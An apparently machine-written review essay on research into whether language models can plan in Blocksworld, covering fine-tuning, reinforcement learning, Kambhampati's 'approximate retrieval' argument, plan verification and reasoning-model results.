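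The probes also remained accurate on problems with six to ten blocks, even for the random-walk models that reached none of the goals. Representing which moves are legal was not enough to find a plan. But the analysis covered only plans without illegal actions, so it can't show whether the models still represented the rules correctly at the point where a plan went wrong.

### Supervised training and reinforcement learning

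Most of these models learned by imitating correct plans, which is called supervised fine-tuning. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own plans and receives a reward when they work, and training makes rewarded plans more likely. Some researchers expect reinforcement learning to produce more general skill, because the model has to find solutions instead of copying them.

Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, give a mathematical argument for part of this view. They treat planning as finding a path through a network in which each point is an arrangement of blocks and each link is a legal move. They assume that the model's choice of next step depends only on the target and the current arrangement. Under that assumption, they prove that a model fully trained by imitation reproduces the frequencies in its training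 data:

P(next step | target, current) = N(target, current, next step) / N(target, current)

Here N counts how often a combination occurs in the training plans. Suppose ten training plans for a certain target pass through arrangement C, and seven of them continue to A and three to B. The trained model will choose A with probability 0.7. If no plan for that target passes through C, the formula does not constrain what the model does there. It may fail even if other training plans contain every link it needs, because imitation does not teach it to join those links into a new route.

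Wang and colleagues also prove that the basic form of reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a correct path and 0 otherwise, amounts to supervised training on the model's own correct paths. Reinforcement learning's advantage comes from exploration, which produces correct paths that were not in the original data. But the model's answers become less varied as training continues, and in their experiments it ended up with a single path for each problem while its score on unseen problems began to fall. Another method, Q-learning, avoided this loss of variety, but only when the model received rewards for individual steps. With a reward only at the end, its accuracy fell almost to zero.

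The theory applies to a very simple setting. The experiments used a transformer with one layer, and each arrangement had its own symbol. The test problems used new pairs of starting points and targets from the same network as the training problems. An extra block would create arrangements for which the model had no symbol. Wang and colleagues can therefore explain better performance on new problems within a domain, but not success with more blocks or in a new domain.

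Experiments with larger models confirm that reinforcement learning can work within a domain. Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CARL*, trained Qwen3-8B on 100 Blocksworld problems and tested it on 500 others from the same benchmark. Its score rose from 31.2% to 73.8% with a standard method, and to 77.2% when they added a reward for attending to the rules in the prompt. The standard method failed with the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, which never found a working plan and so never received a reward. The added reward helped because the model could receive it without solving a problem.

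Belcamino and colleagues ran into the same difficulty with their 1.7-billion-parameter model, so they gave it one round of supervised training before reinforcement learning. The model then wrote three plans for each problem and received a reward based on VAL's check of each plan: 1 if it reached the goal, 0.1 if it was legal but didn't reach the goal, −0.1 if it contained an illegal action, and 0 if VAL couldn't read it. Reinforcement learning raised the share of valid plans in the ten training domains from 51.9% to 78.1%, a little below the 82.9% from three rounds of supervised training in the ordinary format. In Rover and Briefcase, the model still solved none of the 500 problems. It made aimless moves, which the small reward for legal but unsuccessful plans could have encouraged, though the models that had only supervised training made similar ones.

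## The argument against "just train it on planning"

The failures in new domains fit an argument Kambhampati has made since 2023. He holds that training a language model on plans teaches it only to recall them, and that recalling a plan is not planning. The GPT-3 experiment is part of this argument, though he and his colleagues described it differently across publications.

### How the authors described the result

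In a 2022 interview in The Next Web, before the group had published any fine-tuning results, Kambhampati presented its benchmark as something to use "as people improve LLMs via finetuning and other approaches". He evidently thought fine-tuning might help. The article covers the group's earlier tests and mentions fine-tuning only as future work, so it can't serve as a source for the GPT-3 result.

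The result first appeared in the appendix of the February 2023 paper. In the introduction, Valmeekam and colleagues wrote that fine-tuning seemed to have little effect on GPT-3's "dismal performance". In the same paper, they were more hopeful about transformers trained only on sequences of actions and states, though they left open whether these would learn how actions change the world or "mostly get by with pattern finding abilities". This hope doesn't contradict the GPT-3 result, because GPT-3 had learned from general text first.

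When Valmeekam and colleagues rewrote the paper, they moved the experiment into the main text, with the "limited impact" conclusion, and dropped the hopeful passage from their discussion of related work.

Later in 2023, in a column for Communications of the ACM, Kambhampati wrote that the group's "own limited experiments didn't show any significant improvement through fine tuning". He probably meant that the model was still bad at planning, not that the improvement was statistically insignificant, because chance can't explain a rise from 6 to 122 correct plans in 600. He accepted that more data and effort might well raise the score, but said that fine-tuning would then only be turning planning into "memory-based (approximate) retrieval".

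By 2024 Kambhampati's emphasis had moved to generalisation. In an April talk, *Can LLMs Reason & Plan?* (Kambhampati, 2024), he accepted that fine-tuning improves a model's output "on a specific distribution", but his slides list it among the methods that "don't help that much (as they don't generalize enough)". He repeated that line in *On the role of Large Language Models in Planning*, a tutorial at that year's ICML machine-learning conference. The GPT-3 experiment can't support this claim about generalisation because it covered only one kind of problem.

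### The argument in steps

Put together, these statements amount to the following argument:

1. Language models without special training mostly fail at planning.
2. Training on correct plans would solve this only if it taught them to work out plans for themselves.
3. When the Arizona State group tried it, GPT-3 still failed about four times in five.
4. More training might raise the score, but the model would then be retrieving something close to plans it had already seen.
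5. Retrieval is not planning, so this kind of training does not teach a model to plan.

Later experiments with scores above 90% have refuted the empirical premise, that scores stay low after fine-tuning, as a general claim. They don't affect the conceptual premise, that a high score would still be retrieval. If the conceptual premise is right, GPT-3's score hardly matters, because 20% and 95% would lead to the same conclusion.

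Whether a test score could refute the argument depends on what "approximate retrieval" means, and Kambhampati uses the term in a broad and a narrow sense. In his ICML slides, he contrasts a database, which returns records that match a query exactly, with a search engine, which returns similar records unchanged. A language model generates the most likely continuation of its prompt, which need not match any stored text. In the broad sense, everything a language model writes is therefore approximate retrieval, including a correct plan for a problem nobody has posed before. No test could refute that claim, but the claim also places no limit on what a model can solve.

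The narrow sense can be tested. In his column, Kambhampati contrasts solving a problem from scratch with answering "from memory and pattern finding", and he admits that the two are hard to tell apart, in people as well as machines. He gives the example of the job-interview question about why manhole covers are round, which may have revealed something about the first candidates who heard it but now mostly shows who has practised interview questions. For planning problems, he changed the names, since a model that depends on familiar wording should then fail. Adding more blocks or using new domains tests whether a model depends on other kinds of resemblance to familiar problems.

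| Change to the problem | What success would rule out | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| New names | Dependence on familiar words | The model may recognise the domain from its rules and recall a method |
| More blocks | Copying whole plans | The model may combine familiar fragments or follow a memorised procedure |
| New domain | Recalling a method for that domain | The domain may resemble one in the training data |

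Fine-tuned models have handled new names when their training included renamed problems. They have had only partial success with more blocks, and they have failed in new domains. They learned more than a set of plans to copy, but what they learned was specific to the domain. A modest version of Kambhampati's claim therefore holds for the models tested so far, though success in new domains would count against it.

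Failure on renamed problems is harder to interpret, because the strange words may themselves add difficulty. The Arizona State group checked this by giving GPT-4 a glossary that translated every term of Mystery Blocksworld into ordinary block-stacking language. GPT-4 solved 60 of 600 problems with the glossary, compared with 26 without it and 206 in ordinary Blocksworld, so understanding the words was evidently not the only difficulty. Five people were each paid $10 to try one Mystery problem, with a $15 bonus for a valid plan, and all five succeeded. With so few participants, the true success rate could be as low as about 50%, but they did far better than GPT-4.

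One of the ICML slides has the heading "In vs. Out of Distribution is irrelevant", which seems to reject such tests. Kambhampati is talking about the deductive closure of a model's knowledge, meaning everything that follows logically from it. The rules of Blocksworld and a starting arrangement determine which plans will reach a given goal. Fine-tuning gives the model some of those plans, and he sees no reason why that should help it compute the others. He may be right, but the only way to find out is to test the model on problems unlike the ones it trained on, because both sides expect it to succeed on similar ones.

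### Checking a plan

Kambhampati also wrote in the column that a shortcut counts as reasoning only if the reasoner can establish from first principles that the answer is right. A high score alone doesn't show that a model meets this standard. He says in his slides that language models "can't self-verify", which would mean they can't meet it.

In *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans*, Sarrof, Du and colleagues (2026) give a mathematical reason to doubt that this is true of all transformers. They prove that, under an idealised account of training, transformers can learn to check plans longer than any they trained on, provided that every listed effect of an action actually changes something. Blocksworld meets this condition. For example, picking up a block always turns an empty hand into a full one.

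The condition matters because it reduces checking to counting. To find out whether red is on blue at some point in a plan, a model can calculate:

red on blue now = red on blue at the start (1 or 0) + times stacked there − times unstacked from there

The answer is always 1 or 0, no matter how long the plan is. If actions could "add" a fact that was already true, the count would be wrong, and the model would have to find the last action that affected the fact. Sarrof and colleagues show that in some domains where actions can do this, transformers should not be expected to handle longer plans.

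Their proof is about checking plans, which is easier than finding them, and it covers what a transformer can learn, not what GPT-3 or any commercial model has learned. But it does show that the transformer architecture itself doesn't prevent a model from learning to check long Blocksworld plans.

### The study cited in support

To explain the 20% score, Valmeekam and colleagues cited *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (2022), in which Zhang, Li and colleagues trained BERT, an older Google language model, on simple logic problems. Each problem consisted of some facts, some rules and a statement, and the task was to determine whether the statement followed. For example, if Alice is smart and cautious, and anyone smart and cautious is sad, then Alice is sad.

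The researchers generated problems in two ways. In one, they chose facts and rules at random and then worked out which statements were true. In the other, they first decided which statements would be true and then chose rules to fit. Either method can produce any problem in the set, but with different probabilities. The table gives BERT's accuracy in percent by the number of reasoning steps needed. Guessing would score roughly 50%.

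| Training problems | Test problems | 0 steps | 3 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules first | Rules first | 99.9 | 99.3 | 95.5 |
| Rules first | Truth first | 99.8 | 96.0 | 57.3 |
| Truth first | Truth first | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.0 |
| Truth first | Rules first | 97.3 | 54.2 | 69.2 |

BERT was nearly perfect on new problems from the generator it had trained on, but often much worse on problems from the other. Training on problems from both generators didn't fix the problem, since accuracy on six-step problems fell to 55.2% when the researchers slightly changed one of the generators. Zhang and colleagues showed that BERT had enough capacity for the task by setting its weights by hand so that it followed the rules correctly, and this version solved every problem. Training had instead led BERT to rely on statistical clues, such as the number of rules, because a statement is more likely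 to be provable when there are more rules.

This is good evidence that a model can score high without learning the rules, but it doesn't predict a low score on an in-distribution test. If GPT-3 had behaved like BERT, it would have done very well on new problems from the same generator and worse on other problems. The later fine-tuning experiments fit that pattern much better than the GPT-3 result does.

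The citation can be defended by assuming that errors compound over the steps of a plan. BERT had to give one true-or-false answer, whereas a plan fails if a single action is illegal. If statistical clues led a model to a suitable action 80% of the time, an eight-action plan would succeed only about 17% of the time (0.8⁸ ≈ 0.17), which is close to GPT-3's score. But Zhang and colleagues didn't test anything like this, and it's impossible to tell from the published GPT-3 results whether its errors compounded this way.

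### The reply that models lacked exposure

Li and colleagues drew nearly the opposite conclusion from their fine-tuning results. Since just 100 examples raised scores dramatically, they argue that untuned models do badly because of "a lack of exposure to automated planning tasks during pre-training". They say fine-tuning gave the models "System 2 competencies", a term from psychology for slow, deliberate thinking.

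The first part of this reply answers the claim that scores stay low, but not Kambhampati's main point. He also expects exposure to raise scores, because more examples give a model more to retrieve. The two sides disagree about what the model has gained, and Li's results on that question are mixed. Li's models solved far more six-block problems than copying would allow, but training on Blocksworld gave no measurable help with Logistics. If the models had gained a general ability to plan deliberately, they should have improved at least somewhat on Logistics.

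It is also unclear how much Blocksworld data the models had seen in training. Li and colleagues treat Blocksworld as a task with little data online, while Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, think it is probably common in training data because it is a standard test. Both could be right if the web has many descriptions of Blocksworld but few complete plans in the format the models had to use.

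### How others have retold it

Some later summaries of the 2023 work blur these distinctions. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp write that prompting techniques and fine-tuning "did not change this picture" of models that couldn't plan. That overstates the failure of fine-tuning, which had already produced scores of around 90% on small problems. Bohnet and colleagues recall the 2023 paper as having shown that planning is an area "where models struggle to generalize". The tests of untuned GPT-4 on Mystery Blocksworld partly support that, but the fine-tuning experiment does not. Sarrof and colleagues, by contrast, quote "LLMs still can't plan" as a slogan but count fine-tuning among the methods that have brought considerable progress.

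### What reasoning models add

Reasoning models learn, largely through reinforcement learning, to write out their reasoning at length before they answer. They are a test of the broader claim that training can't produce planning, but not a replication of the GPT-3 experiment, because their developers trained them on many kinds of problems and haven't disclosed exactly which.

OpenAI's o1 was an early example. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati) tested it on PlanBench in September 2024 and called its performance "a quantum improvement", but still far from saturating the benchmark. A month later, *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, from the same group, described earlier language models as "approximate retrievers" and o1 as seemingly trained to be "an approximate reasoner". This was a considerable concession, because if training made o1 a reasoner of any kind,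 the argument against training applies only to certain methods, such as imitating finished plans. The group still considered o1 fallible and expensive, and argued that a cheaper model combined with an external checker could sometimes match it.

The group had already tried such a combination. For 50 Blocksworld problems that GPT-4 had failed, they used VAL to identify the errors in its plans and let GPT-4 try again up to 15 times. It solved 41 of the 50, after an average of 3.68 rounds of feedback. In Mystery Blocksworld, it solved only 5 of 50.

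Kambhampati's group has since used the same idea to explain reasoning models. The position paper *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) describes how DeepSeek-R1 was trained. External verifiers check the model's attempted solutions, and their verdicts serve as the rewards for reinforcement learning. The group calls this "compiling the signal from the verifier into the model parameters". The checking that VAL did for GPT-4 after each attempt now takes place during training. This description is less generous than "approximate reasoner", and it recalls the 2024 slides, where Kambhampati compared fine-tuning to compiling someone else's deliberate reasoning into one's own intuition. But it doesn't establish how far the resulting ability extends.

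Corrêa and his co-authors provide better evidence on that. They generated 45 new problems in each of eight domains and gave the models no outside tools. They then replaced all the names with random strings, much as the random version of Mystery Blocksworld does. The table shows how many of the 45 Blocksworld problems were solved by each model and by Scorpion Maidu, a conventional planner.

| Model or planner | Ordinary names | Random names |
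|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 19 | 3 |
| GPT-5 | 21 | 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28 | 25 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 35 | 39 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34 | 31 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 29 | 29 |

DeepSeek-R1 still depended heavily on familiar names. By the test Kambhampati proposed in 2023, the Gemini models did not, and their small changes in either direction could be due to chance.

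The models could still have been recalling a method. In its written reasoning, Gemini 3.1 Pro often recognised Blocksworld and three other domains from their rules alone, but it never identified the remaining four. If recognition explained its success, its score should have fallen much further in those four. Instead, it fell by seven points in both groups, from 141 to 134 out of 180 in the domains it never identified and from 104 to 97 out of 180 in the ones it recognised. This is strong evidence against simple recall, though all eight domains were public and the model may have used a resemblance without mentioning it. Problems from a newly invented domain would be a stricter test.

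Bohnet and colleagues looked more closely at how such a model succeeds. They gave Gemini 3 Pro problems in which it had to dig certain blocks out of separate towers and stack them into a new one. The shortest possible plan has a length of

2 × (total number of blocks on top of the target blocks) + 2 × (number of target blocks − 1)

Three target blocks with two, three and four blocks on top need 2 × 9 + 2 × 2 = 22 actions. The model produced shortest plans for some problems with more than 100 target blocks. When the researchers disguised the task as an abstract graph puzzle, the model failed occasionally from about 90 target blocks and consistently beyond 150. LAMA, a conventional planner, failed at about 25 target blocks, though it had only 60 seconds per problem.

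These problems are long but require little search, because a fixed recipe (clear each target block, then build the tower from the bottom) always gives a shortest plan. The hard part is keeping track of hundreds of blocks listed in scrambled order. Kambhampati, however, regards handling the interactions between goals as the core of planning. The researchers introduced some interaction by putting two target blocks in each tower. Gemini 3 Pro still found a valid plan about 58% of the time, but the share of problems it solved with a shortest plan fell from 21% to 10%. The 21% seems inconsistent with the researchers' statement that the model's successful plans in the simpler version were always optimal.

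Bohnet and colleagues conclude from the model's written reasoning that it simulates the moves step by step. Kambhampati would object to that evidence. He warned in his 2024 slides that models trained to write out a search before their answer had "no actual causal connection between the trace and the plan". Even if the written steps reflect how the model finds its plans, the model may be carrying out a familiar procedure. Corrêa and his co-authors found that Gemini 3.1 Pro often used the textbook method of unstacking everything first.
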